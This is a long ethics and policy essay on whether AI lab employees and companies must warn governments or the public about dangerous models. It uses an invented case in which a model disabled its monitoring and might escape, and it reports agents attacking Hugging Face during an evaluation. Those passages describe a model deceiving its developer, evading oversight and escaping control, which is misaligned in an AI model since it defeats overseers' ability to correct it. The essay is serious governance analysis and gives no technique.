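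Under the third principle, on open criticism, staff could take their concerns to the public as well as to the board, regulators or independent experts, provided they protected trade secrets and other intellectual property. The tester could tell a newspaper that she thinks her employer is close to losing control of a model. But she probably could not publish the logs that made her think so, and readers would have to take her word for it.

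Under the fourth principle, a company would promise not to retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks "after other processes have failed." The signatories accepted that staff should avoid releasing such information unnecessarily and that, once an adequate anonymous process exists, staff should try it first. Until then, employees "should retain their freedom to report their concerns to the public."

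This clause makes warning the public a last resort. Staff must first try a process that includes regulators, so governments would normally have a chance to act before the public heard anything confidential. A company that never sets up a process has no such protection against staff going public, which gives it a good reason to set one up. But the signatories did not define "adequate" or "failed", or set a deadline. If a regulator thanked the tester for her report and then said nothing for four months, she would have to guess whether the process had failed, and her career might depend on whether her employer agreed.

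Companies have decent reasons to be wary of this principle. Test results can show an attacker how to get around a safeguard, and teams may write down less of what they find if any colleague could publish it. To limit the damage, a company could offer staff a trusted outsider who would decide with them which details the public needed. A flat ban on releasing confidential information would stop staff from explaining any alarm they expressed.

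The letter's four principles bind only companies. They would leave staff free to warn the public without obliging them to, so someone could sign the letter, see the results in the invented case and tell nobody without breaking any part of it. Leaving out a duty seems right for a letter on which nearly half the signatories felt they had to hide their names, since they could hardly demand that other people go public. But an employee who is free to warn may still choose silence. The tester probably owns equity too, and an alarm could make it worth much less, so she has a personal reason to give the officials another month.

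### What the companies changed

OpenAI has rolled back its exit agreements, though Saunders stresses that it did so only after they became public and under heavy pressure from inside and outside the company. Its staff are now free to go to outside authorities, which meets part of the second principle, but its ban on media leaks has no general exception for cases where everything else has failed.

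In the version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect in July 2026, Anthropic promises not to impose non-disparagement obligations on employees, former employees or job candidates in a way that could discourage them from publicly raising safety concerns about the company. Any non-disparagement clause must leave people free to raise safety concerns and to disclose that the clause exists. Allowing that disclosure makes it much harder to silence people in secret.

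These terms come close to the letter's first principle, although they do not mention vested equity. Anthropic's anonymous channel for reporting breaches lets staff choose among recipients, and the company promises them protection from retaliation. If the report concerns the executive in charge of the policy, at least one recipient must be a board member. In March 2026, Anthropic said it had added more reporting channels and a way for staff to ask informally whether something might be a breach. These channels fall short of the second principle because the policy does not promise an anonymous route to regulators or independent experts. The policy also has no equivalent of the fourth principle, so an Anthropic employee who published confidential test results after the board and the government had both ignored them would have to rely on the law or the company's goodwill.

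The first principle was still in dispute at Google DeepMind in November 2026. The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks*, relaying Washington Post reporting, described a petition against a contract term that forbids staff to criticise the company even after they leave. Wilkins (2026), in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*, reported growing frustration among employees in London. Google told the Post that it had always encouraged "an open dialogue about safety and responsibility" and did not plan to enforce the term against former staff. It had begun to drop the term from new contracts but had not changed existing ones. One employee replied that if the term was unenforceable, its purpose was "to basically intimidate people."

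Whatever its purpose, a ban that a company does not plan to enforce can still keep people quiet. Before speaking, a former researcher would have to trust that Google would not change its mind, and a cautious person with a mortgage might not take that risk. If Google means what it told the Post, it could easily write to everyone with an old contract and release them from the term.

Contracts keep some employees quiet, but those who are free to criticise their company may still fear dismissal. OpenAI and its critics disagree about why it dismissed some of its staff in 2026.

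### From permission to duty

A tester may be free to warn the public without being obliged to. De George sets five conditions for a duty to go public, but only three of them are needed for permission. Lee (2006), in *DeGeorge's Conditions*, quotes him as saying that an employee may go public if the harm is serious, she has reported it to her superiors and she has exhausted internal channels. She has a duty to do so if she also has documented evidence and strong grounds for thinking that publicity will prevent the harm.

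The tester can meet the conditions for permission, though none of them fits her case exactly. Few harms are more serious than a lasting loss of human control, but De George refers to harm that the product *will* do. He was writing about cases like the Ford Pinto, a car whose petrol tank could rupture and burn in a rear-end collision. With so many Pintos on the road, some were almost bound to catch fire, whereas an escape by the model is a single event that may never happen. A serious risk ought to count too, because it would be perverse to let engineers warn about a few certain deaths but forbid them to warn about a fair chance of millions of deaths.

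De George also imagines an engineer whose superiors dismiss the concern, but the tester's superiors agree with her about the danger and disagree only about telling the public. She can therefore skip the usual step of convincing her manager and take that disagreement straight to the board.

Exhausting the internal channels could take more time than she has. The wording Lee quotes leaves out the exception for urgent danger that TU Delft's version includes. With four of the six months left, some such exception is sensible, and a letter to the board with a deadline of a few days would probably be enough. De George's test for permission does not require her to try the government as well, so the last-resort condition is stricter in this respect. She may have trouble meeting that condition, because a junior researcher might never learn what the officials told her bosses.

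The two conditions that turn permission into duty are much harder to meet for AI. Her documents must convince a reasonable, impartial observer that her view is correct and that "the company policy is wrong." Her logs may well prove that the model disabled its monitoring, but not that it could escape within six months, and they are even weaker evidence that the company is wrong to give the officials more time.

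Companies with full access to the evidence have similar trouble. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed one of the company's thresholds for automating AI research, but acknowledged that ruling this out with confidence was getting harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like." If a company has to rely on subjective judgement, a single employee is unlikely to have proof.

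Saunders's ranking of evidence helps to explain why. He put mathematical proof that a system is safe at the top and "vibes" at the bottom. He placed a solid theory that lets people estimate the risk precisely just below proof. Physicists had something like this before the first nuclear test in 1945, when they calculated that the explosion would not ignite the atmosphere. Saunders thinks such a theory is probably impossible for AI. The tester has evidence from further down his list, a demonstration that a system can behave dangerously. She can show what the model did, but nobody has a theory that would turn her result into a reliable probability of escape.

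To meet De George's demand for documents, the tester would probably have to copy confidential files, which is the act most likely to get her sued. An employee who never copies anything might never meet this condition, and so might never have the duty.

A lot depends on who has to prove what. De George asks the employee to prove that there is a danger, whereas Saunders would ask the company to prove that the risk is worth taking. One of his principles is that nobody should impose significant risks on others without "overwhelming evidence of net benefit", and he suggested that benefits might have to be ten times the costs. He also wanted independent people to review the case. On this approach, the tester would need to show only that her employer has no good argument that its model is safe, which she could document much more easily than a danger.

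But many models might fail Saunders's test. Some readers objected at the time that a tenfold margin would paralyse honest developers, and a duty to warn based on it could oblige much of the industry's staff to raise the alarm. A sensible standard for employees probably lies between the two. The tester might have a duty to warn when independent experts would find her evidence alarming and the company has no answer they would accept, though she would still need a lawful way to show them the evidence.

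De George's final condition requires strong evidence that publicity "will in fact prevent" the harm. Publicity about the Pinto could lead to a recall, and in the meantime owners could drive something else. The public cannot recall an AI model, and if the danger comes from the rival's model, neither can the tester's employer. Even on TU Delft's less demanding version, the tester would be guessing how voters, officials and a competitor would react to something they had never seen before.

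This condition is also in tension with the last-resort condition. A last-resort duty begins when governments have failed to act, but an alarm about AI will mostly succeed by getting governments to act. The tester would have to believe that officials will not respond to a private briefing but will respond to public pressure. That is possible, since politicians often ignore experts until voters are angry. But the duty then covers a fairly narrow range of cases and excludes the worst ones, in which the government cannot or will not act at all. If De George is right, the tester is allowed to raise the alarm in those cases but does not have to.

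### Complicity

In *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing*, the philosopher Michael Davis (1996) argued that accounts like De George's are inconsistent with what we know about real whistleblowers. Whistleblowers usually suffer greatly for speaking out, which is strange if their duty is an ordinary one to prevent harm when they can do so without unreasonable sacrifice. They also tend to fail, and sometimes there is no longer any harm to prevent.

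He tested his alternative on Roger Boisjoly, an engineer who had argued against launching the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986. The shuttle broke apart soon after take-off, killing all seven people on board. Boisjoly then testified before the presidential commission that investigated the disaster. His testimony could not save the crew, yet most people think he was right to give it. Anyone who wants to explain why with a theory based on preventing harm has to find some other harm, such as a false official record.

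Davis bases the duty to warn on a duty to avoid complicity, meaning a share in someone else's wrong. In Jing's summary of the view in *Speaking Truth to Power?*, members of an organisation ought to disclose its wrongdoing if this would keep them from being complicit in it. On this view, complicity is wrong in itself, whatever the consequences. Davis has in mind people who belong to the organisation voluntarily and whose own work contributes to the wrong.

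This removes the hardest of De George's conditions for the tester. If her company is doing something seriously wrong and her work is part of it, she has to speak even if she expects her warning to fail. Her evidence has to justify her own belief, but it doesn't have to convince every impartial stranger. The theory also explains why the duty falls on her and not on a well-informed journalist, who has no part in building the model.

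However, Davis's approach applies only if the company is doing wrong. Leaders who have found a danger, briefed the government and are waiting for a reply are not obviously wrongdoers, though they look much worse if they keep training the model in the meantime. The approach replaces an argument about how likely a disaster is with one about whether the company is behaving badly, which her colleagues may find just as hard to settle.

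The theory also gives an odd result if the rival's model is the dangerous one. The tester did not help build that model, so under the theory she is not complicit and has no duty to warn anyone, even though the public is in just as much danger. An account based on preventing harm handles this case better. Defenders of De George have also replied that Davis misunderstood the conditions and misread cases such as Challenger. Neither theory seems to capture everything that matters about AI. Plausibly, the tester has one reason to speak because people may die and another because she helped create the danger, and her duty is strongest when both apply.

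Some writers think it is a mistake to focus on individual duties. Jing describes an account by Ceva and Bocchiola in which whistleblowing is a practice that helps an organisation correct itself. Everyone's role depends on other people doing theirs properly, so reporting a failure is part of the job. This fits a head of safety well, since the company pays that person to tell the board when a model is dangerous. Jing objects that the account relies on organisations that are already open and work well. In the invented case, the tester would be considering a public warning because the company's own process had not resolved the problem.

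### How much a duty can ask

Many people who would admire the tester for warning the public will still hesitate to say that she must. Boot raises this doubt about whistleblowers in general, and adds that going to the media poses more ethical questions than reporting internally or to a regulator. Jing calls theories of individual duty unrealistic because they rely on extraordinary people. De George disliked the idea of the engineer as a moral hero, which helps explain why he set such strict conditions for a duty.

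Engineering ethicists sometimes start from the ordinary duty to help a person in danger. Santa Clara University's *Occidental Engineering Case Study Part 7* sets out an account in which this duty depends on how serious the need is, how close someone is to it, whether that person can help without harming themselves or compromising other important duties, and whether anyone else can help. It counts knowledge as a form of closeness, so the engineers who best understand a technology have a special duty to protect the public from it.

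The tester's case is strong on need and closeness but weak on damage to herself, because she may lose her job and perhaps her profession. It is harder to judge whether anyone else can help, because dozens of colleagues may have seen the same results. Each of them can reasonably think that someone more senior, or with less to lose, will speak, and if they all think this way, nobody warns the public. A general right to speak does not solve this problem, and a general duty may not do much either if everybody shares it equally.

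A uniform duty would also be unfair. A senior researcher who has already sold some shares can afford to lose a job, while a junior colleague whose visa depends on the employer might have to leave the country. Ethicists who study whistleblowing have similarly pointed out that social status affects how harshly employers and communities treat people who speak up.

The size of the possible harm, however, strengthens the case for a duty to warn. Fear of losing a job might excuse someone for keeping quiet about padded invoices, but it is a much weaker excuse when the alternative is mass death. It would be strange to hold that people must wade into a pond to save one child but may ignore a danger to everybody to protect their unvested shares. This argument is strong when the tester has good evidence and some chance of being heard, but weaker when she has neither, because she would be giving up a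 great deal for a warning that might be mistaken or change nothing.

The obvious response is to protect staff who warn the public before requiring anyone to do so. If companies accepted all four of the letter's principles, people with a duty to warn would risk much less by fulfilling it. It would also make sense to give the duty to a few named people rather than to all staff. The head of safety and whoever signs the company's risk assessments could agree, when they take the job, to warn the public if the last-resort condition is met. In return, the company would guarantee their equity and pay their legal costs. Other staff would keep the right to warn but have no duty to do so. The named people would know that they could not wait for somebody else to act, and a junior employee on a visa would not have to choose between doing her duty and staying in the country.

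A company could undermine this arrangement by appointing people who are hard to alarm. That is a good reason to keep the wider right to warn, because a tester who thinks the head of safety has failed could still warn the public herself.

### Professional codes

Other professions have already written something like this duty into their rules. According to *Engineering Ethics*, an encyclopedia article, virtually all engineering codes now make the health, safety and welfare of the public an engineer's primary obligation, ahead of those to clients and employers. Writers on whistleblowing usually cite the code of the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), an American body.

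*Whistle-blowing and morality* describes how some of them get from this code to a duty. They argue that whistleblowing must be mandatory because the first canon puts the public first, and loyalty to the employer comes only in the fourth. In a textbook the paper quotes, Martin and Schinzinger write that whenever the conditions for permissible whistleblowing are met, "there is also an obligation to whistleblow." This reading removes De George's middle ground, so a tester who is permitted to speak is also obliged to. But the ranking of the canons shows only that public safety should take priority when it conflicts with loyalty. The tester still has to work out, without help from the ranking, whether an alarm would make the public safer.

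The codes also differ about whom to tell. Scientific American's *When Engineers Become Whistleblowers* says the engineers' society instructs its members to report safety violations to the appropriate outside authorities if they find no recourse at work. An outside authority is not the public, and for advanced AI it may be unclear which authority is appropriate. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) asks its members to disclose promptly anything that might endanger the public, without naming a recipient. A member could reasonably read this as covering a public warning, or only an email to the safety team.

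The code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) is the closest to AI researchers' own work. It requires members to report signs of risk in a system that might lead to harm. It says that blowing the whistle may be necessary if their leaders do nothing, but adds that careless or misguided reports can themselves do harm. The duty to report is therefore firm and the duty to go further is much more tentative, which is roughly De George's position.

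None of these codes has much force inside an AI company. A civil engineer who ignores a danger to the public can lose the licence needed to approve designs. An AI researcher needs no licence to train a model and need not belong to any professional body. The ACM can expel members but can't stop them from working. The codes are more useful as evidence of what a profession can reasonably expect. Engineers have accepted for decades that public safety comes before loyalty to an employer, and it is hard to see why people who build systems they themselves call potentially catastrophic should accept less.

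### Resigning instead of warning

Saunders wrote his principles for people who, like him, had found themselves helping to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he describes as AI roughly able to do most things a human can. He had been imagining what he would have done as a physicist on the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. Apart from the principle about evidence of benefit, he asks people who make dangerous decisions to:

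- seek the broadest legitimate authority they can, at least from people with no conflict of interest;
- write down when they would stop racing, and how;
- find out how close their rivals really are;
- weigh how bad a rival's victory would be against the dangers of the race;
- make a serious attempt at alternatives such as negotiation;
- avoid giving power to people whom nobody can hold accountable;
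- notice when they can no longer uphold their own principles.

A public alarm is not among them. Saunders lists warning signs for the last principle, such as colleagues withholding important information or nobody correcting bad decisions. He admits it is hard to know what to do at that point, but thinks "the safest default option is to just leave."

Resigning lets the tester avoid contributing further to the project without copying files or predicting how Congress will react. It can also serve as a warning if she explains her reasons, as Jacob Coxon did when he resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. But if she leaves quietly, the public learns nothing. The company also keeps whatever she built, so on Davis's theory she may remain complicit after she leaves.

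She would also lose her influence over the company, and Saunders's own experience suggests that this can matter. The first draft of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for measuring and managing severe risks, left open whether the company would release a model that it knew to be at the "Critical" level, meaning one that could endanger humanity as a whole. Saunders and several colleagues objected, and OpenAI committed not to release such models unless it could reduce the risk. Many or perhaps all of them had left the company by the time he wrote about this. If the most worried people are always the first to resign, a company could end up with nobody who would object the next time or recognise when to warn the public.

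Staying and objecting can also fail. In 1945, the physicist Leo Szilárd and other scientists signed a petition asking President Truman to offer Japan terms of surrender before using the atomic bomb. Saunders recounts that the petition went to James Byrnes to pass on, but somebody diverted it and Truman never received it. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, responded by looking for evidence that Szilárd had broken the law. The signatories had appealed to their own government through what looked like the proper channel, much as the leaders in the invented case did when they briefed Washington. The tester cannot tell whether that briefing reached anyone with the power to act on it.

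## The view that warnings should go to governments and outside evaluators

Some people think the leaders in the invented case chose the right audience when they briefed Washington. On this view, a frontier developer that fears a catastrophe has a duty to give its evidence to governments and independent experts, who can then decide what the public needs to hear. Most people could do little about a dangerous model, whereas a government may be able to order a company to stop using it.

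Officials have the biggest advantage when the danger comes from a rival, because the company can't inspect the rival's model, but a government with the right powers can demand the rival's test results. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena in September 2026, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

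Officials can also examine evidence that a company shouldn't publish, such as exactly how its model evaded monitoring. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) cites the risk of misuse as a reason to show some evidence to evaluators but not the public. Anthropic adds that some of its safety information is commercially sensitive, but that is a weaker reason for secrecy when lives are at stake.

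Evaluators can catch a false alarm before it reaches the public. Perhaps the model in the invented case switched off its monitor because of a badly written instruction, or a bug made an ordinary crash look like concealment. An evaluator who has seen dozens of such tests might spot this within days. If the company has told only an evaluator and a few officials, it can apologise and carry on, but it could never fully withdraw a warning that had frightened millions of people.

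These are good reasons for a company to tell officials and evaluators first. Whether it should tell anyone else depends on what those officials and evaluators would do with the warning.

### A reporting scheme from 2024

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes a reporting system that companies could join voluntarily or governments could make compulsory. Only governments would receive details of how a company builds and trains its models, including upcoming training runs. Governments, other developers and independent experts would receive reports on risks, harms and safeguards. These reports would cover near misses and any evidence that a model could deceive people or seek power, so the invented case would clearly qualify.

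A developer would receive other companies' reports only if it contributed its own. Versions sent to competitors and experts could leave out the reporting company's name to protect its reputation, while trusted government bodies would normally see it. Kolt and colleagues also suggested that developers pay a deposit and get it back gradually as they cooperate.

The proposal did not include the public among the recipients, so people would learn of a danger only if a recipient chose to announce it. It also left the timing open. A report might be due a set number of days before or after a model's release, or when the model crossed a capability threshold. That was reasonable for a first sketch, but the leaders in the hypothetical case would need to know whether they had to report within a day or within three months.

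Kolt and colleagues acknowledged that governments might lack the capacity to protect, understand or respond to the reports, and that a legal duty to disclose test results might add to companies' incentive to test less. They could cite President Biden's executive order as a start on compulsory reporting, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

Companies in an industry body, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, have since agreed to share information with each other about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). The institute found it unclear how companies were using the agreement.

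### California's duty to report incidents

California made some reporting compulsory with SB 53, its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Four kinds of event count:

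- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), alters them or steals them, and death or injury results;
- a catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk, and does so outside a test meant to provoke this behaviour.

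SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve certain conduct, such as expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction or a model evading its developer's control.

Only the deception clause can apply before anyone suffers harm. It fits the invented model well, but if the testers had set out to see whether the model would disable its monitoring, the company wouldn't have to report the incident to the state. This exception makes sense because companies constantly provoke bad behaviour in tests, and officials couldn't read a report on every instance. Yet a company is most likely to find an early sign of danger in such tests. The duty also covers only a developer's own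 models, so the leaders wouldn't have to report their fears about the rival.

Another provision would probably require the company to report its conclusions eventually. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must send the state a summary of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. Summaries are due every three months or on another reasonable schedule, so the state could receive one halfway through the six months.

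The public would probably not see these reports, because they are exempt from California's public records law. From 2027 the office must give the legislature and governor a yearly report on critical safety incidents, but the information will be anonymised and aggregated. A reader might learn that the state had reviewed four incidents, but not that a particular company feared losing control of its newest model. However, SB 53 forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a company that had privately reported a grave danger would risk breaking the law if it kept telling the public that everything was fine.

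An attack in July 2026 tested the scheme. During a cybersecurity evaluation, about 700 of OpenAI's AI agents, which carry out tasks with little human direction, attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Mission Local, a San Francisco news outlet, reported that an official from the Office of Emergency Services told state legislators the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. The public learned of it from OpenAI and from outside investigators the company had given access.

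OpenAI then asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). It also proposed that the law cover conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. This would cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face, but not the hypothetical model, which has deceived only its own developer.

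In November, California sued OpenAI. According to Xinhua, the complaint alleges that OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 incidents to investigators in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*, reports that the state also accuses OpenAI of withholding "the full universe of incidents" and answering subpoenas largely with public information and redacted documents. OpenAI had said in August that it was isolating its tests better and adding monitoring, and that the July incident had not affected customer data.

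If the figures in the complaint are right, officials learned far more than the public, as supporters of private reporting would hope. But they learned it from an investigation that began after the attack, not from SB 53's incident reports. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said at an August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law. Outsiders can't be sure which companies it covers, because the threshold depends on how much computing power a company used in training. In January 2026, the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* listed only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known frontier developers under the act.

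*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting California's SB 53 into practice, notes that New York and Illinois have followed with similar frameworks. It concludes that California still needs to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

### The European Union's deadlines

The EU's AI Act requires companies with the most advanced general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. They can comply by following a voluntary code of practice. The code's chapter on severe risks, which Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces, sets a deadline for each kind of harm:

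- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, such as a cyberattack or a model copying its own weights out of the company;
- ten days for a death;
- 15 days for serious harm to someone's health, to property or to the environment, or for a breach of fundamental rights.

The reporting period starts when the company knows or reasonably suspects that its model was involved. The first report must describe the harm, the chain of events, the model's role and any action the company recommends that officials take. The company then updates the report at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and files a final version within 60 days after that.

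All of these deadlines depend on something having already gone wrong, or on the company suspecting that its model caused it. The invented model hasn't escaped yet, so none of them would apply. The code defines a near miss as a serious incident that could have happened but didn't, and treats data on near misses as background to an incident report. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), a study of nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries, defines incidents more broadly, to include events that could have caused harm.

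The code does require companies to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier of risk they have reached so far, and to explain their reasoning. An honest estimate could give officials months of notice, but a company could easily state a range of dates so wide that nobody would act on it.

EU confidentiality rules cover what the AI Office receives. Companies publish summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks, and they can remove sensitive commercial information. The code doesn't require anyone to publish incident reports, so Europeans might never learn that a company had filed one.

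The Commission can do more with a warning than California's emergency office can. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission's powers to request information, gain access to models and recall them took effect on 2 August 2026. A recall would seriously threaten a product on sale in Europe, but it would presumably do much less about an unreleased model running inside an American company.

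### What evaluators can say in public

Evaluators have no power to stop a model, but they are useful recipients if officials ignore the warning, because they can often publish their conclusions. They also help meet De George's requirement for evidence that would convince an impartial observer, since an evaluator with enough access could rerun the tests in the invented case and confirm what happened.

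Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy shows how slowly outside review can work in normal times. When the policy requires a full external review, the company sends its Risk Report to a reviewer within a week of submitting it to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and asks the reviewer to comment publicly within 30 days. The public may therefore hear the reviewer's opinion about five weeks after the board receives the report. The reviewer assesses the reasoning, sets out any disagreements and judges whether the company has redacted too much. The Trust can also ask for a review in other cases, and that review may stay private.

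An evaluator's freedom to speak depends on its contract. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had the right to veto their review or redact any part of it. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. But a company that had never used its veto might do so if a warning would cost it a great deal of money.

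Anthropic also had the right to redact METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and this time it used that right. METR freely shared its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, explaining that it wanted to keep out confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers." METR had secured the right to say that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it, so readers at least knew what kind of evidence was missing.

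A company can also limit what evaluators look at. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI let investigators from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, examine only an 18-day period, although it had detected irregular activity as early as May. Mission Local reports that the investigators agreed not to look into how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how effectively it had responded. So they could tell the public what the agents had done, but not whether OpenAI should have stopped them sooner.

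Anthropic's newer arrangement with embedded evaluators is more promising. Anthropic announced in October 2026 that a METR team had started, and says METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. If the rival in the invented case had a similar arrangement with METR, METR might know whether both companies' models behaved the same way. Confidentiality would probably prevent METR from telling either company, but a government could ask both to lift the restriction.

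### When officials have the warning and do nothing

The case for private warnings depends on somebody in government responding. A duty to warn the public as a last resort would apply only when nobody has, so supporters of private warnings have to find another recipient. They have some good options, because government is made up of many bodies with different powers and politics. A company that gets nowhere with the White House could try Congress, California or Brussels. Under SB 53, state officials may also pass incident reports to the legislature or the federal government.

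Trying them one after another would use up the six months. Briefing them all on the same day would be better, but if none of them acts, the company has no private options left. The secrecy may even make inaction more likely, because voters can't punish officials for ignoring a warning they never heard about.

The physicists who worked on the atomic bomb faced this problem in 1945. In June, a committee of seven scientists in Chicago, chaired by James Franck, wrote a report warning that the United States would lose other countries' trust and set off an arms race if it launched a surprise nuclear attack on Japan. They proposed first demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island, in front of representatives of the United Nations. Franck took the report to Washington but could not see Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, so he left it with Stimson's office. A few days later, four senior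 physicists who advised the government, including Robert Oppenheimer, wrote that they saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use."

Szilárd's petition followed in July with 70 signatures. Saunders names James Byrnes as the go-between. In the usual account, though, the petition went up through the project's own chain of command, and General Groves held it until 1 August, five days before the United States bombed Hiroshima.

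Both warnings stayed inside official channels, and neither changed the decision. The government's advisers considered and rejected a demonstration, which was Franck's main idea, though his report may never have reached Stimson. Truman, however, never saw the petition. A company that briefs officials today may not be able to tell whether they have rejected its warning or lost it, which is a good reason to insist on a written reply.

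It is much less clear that going public would have worked. The physicists would have revealed the bomb to Japan and the Soviet Union during the war, and would probably have gone to prison. Americans might not have sided with them either, since 85% approved of the bombings in a Gallup poll that August. Public argument seems to have achieved more after the war. Many of the scientists campaigned against a bill that would have given the military a large role in controlling atomic energy, and in 1946 Congress put a civilian commission in charge instead.

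The physicists were also asking a government to give up its own plan, whereas an AI company would be asking a government to restrain private firms. Officials should find the company's request easier to grant, unless they see the companies' models as weapons in a contest with another country.

### Publishing after a delay

Computer security researchers face a similar problem. If they publish a flaw in a program immediately, criminals can use it before anyone has fixed it, but if they tell only the company that makes the program, it may do nothing for years. Many researchers therefore report the flaw privately and say that they will publish it after a fixed time. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for such flaws, normally gives companies 90 days, or seven if attackers are already exploiting the flaw. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University generally allows 45 days.

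The leaders in the invented case briefed officials two months ago. A 90-day deadline would have them publish in a month, leaving about three months for somebody to act, while a 45-day deadline would have had them publish two weeks ago. The model clause set out earlier uses 30 days and drops the delay when the company expects the harm within 60 days, for much the same reason that Project Zero shortens its deadline during an attack.

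The comparison with software is imperfect because a software company can usually fix its program, and customers can protect themselves by installing the update. With a warning about AI, there may be no fix available to officials or the public. The AI company would therefore need to publish a request along with its warning, for example that legislators require every developer to suspend work on similar models. It should never publish details that would help someone evade monitoring, however long officials have had to respond.

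Security researchers usually gain credit by publishing, so companies believe their deadlines. An AI company would lose money by publishing its warning, so it might keep giving officials more time. It could commit itself to a deadline by giving an evaluator a finished warning on the day it briefs the government, with instructions to publish it on a set date unless the evaluator agrees that officials are acting. This would work only if the company gave up any right to veto or redact the warning.

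Since 2025, Project Zero has also announced each flaw within about a week of reporting it, naming the product and the deadline but giving no technical details. An AI company could similarly announce that it had warned the government of a serious danger and would explain the danger publicly in 30 days. Officials could no longer ignore the warning quietly, but everybody else would spend a month fearing the worst, with no details to check. It might be better to tell a few senior legislators from both parties about the deadline instead, so that people outside the agency that received the warning could ask what the agency was doing about it.

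A government could defeat any of these arrangements by classifying the evidence or ordering the company to stay silent. The evaluator might then face the same order, and the company would have to decide whether to break the law.

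## The view that a company that warns must also stop

Officials who hear the warning in the invented case will probably ask whether the company has stopped training the model. If it hasn't, they have a good reason to doubt the warning, because people who think a machine may kill everyone do not usually keep building it. Some people therefore argue that a company that warns of a grave danger must also stop training, and that governments will believe it only if it does.

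The essay that urges one developer to close takes this view furthest. It proposes that any one frontier developer announce that powerful AI could end the human race, that nobody knows how to make it safe, and that the company is shutting down because it doesn't want to be responsible. The essay concedes that this probably wouldn't produce sensible regulation or persuade every rival to slow down. It claims only that closing would work better than racing ahead while doing a little safety research. Legislators would find it hard to ignore a company that gave up a business worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Other developers, several of which have blamed their speed on their rivals, would see that one company was willing to stop before the others did.

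A company can stop without closing, though. In the hypothetical case, the company should clearly halt the model that disabled its monitoring. It is less obvious that the company should also withdraw its older models, or close when the danger comes from a rival. The case for these larger sacrifices depends mostly on what other people would conclude from them.

### Costly signals

A statement carries information if a sincere speaker is more likely to make it than an insincere one. Making the statement expensive can help only if the expense deters insincere speakers more than sincere ones. Suppose a company that fears a catastrophe would pay up to *S* to be believed, and a company that only wants publicity would pay up to *P*. An act that costs *C* separates them if *P* < *C* < *S*, because only the company that fears a catastrophe will pay. Economists call such an act a costly signal.

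Real signals are rarely this clear, so it helps to think in probabilities. Suppose officials initially see a 20% chance that the company is sincere. This number and those below are invented.

| What the company does | Chance a sincere company would do it | Chance an insincere company would do it | Officials' new estimate that it is sincere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues a press release | 90% | 60% | 27% |
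| Delays a product | 50% | 10% | 56% |
| Shuts down | 10% | 0.1% | 96% |

A press release costs little and may attract investors, so it barely changes the officials' minds. A delay loses sales, but companies also delay products that aren't ready. A company that pauses releases, as Anthropic did in November 2026, may still train new models and use them internally. A shutdown is much stronger evidence of sincerity because it destroys the business that an insincere warning would be meant to promote. Similarly, Jacob Coxon, who forfeited equity when he resigned from Anthropic, gave stronger evidence of sincerity than a colleague who posts a warning and stays.

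The table also shows how much a company undermines its warning by carrying on. If officials think that only 10% of sincere companies would shut down, then seeing this one continue lowers their estimate of the chance that it is sincere from 20% to about 18%. If they think 80% would, the estimate falls to about 5%. The damage therefore depends heavily on whether officials accept that a frightened company might reasonably keep going, so a company that intends to do so needs to explain why.

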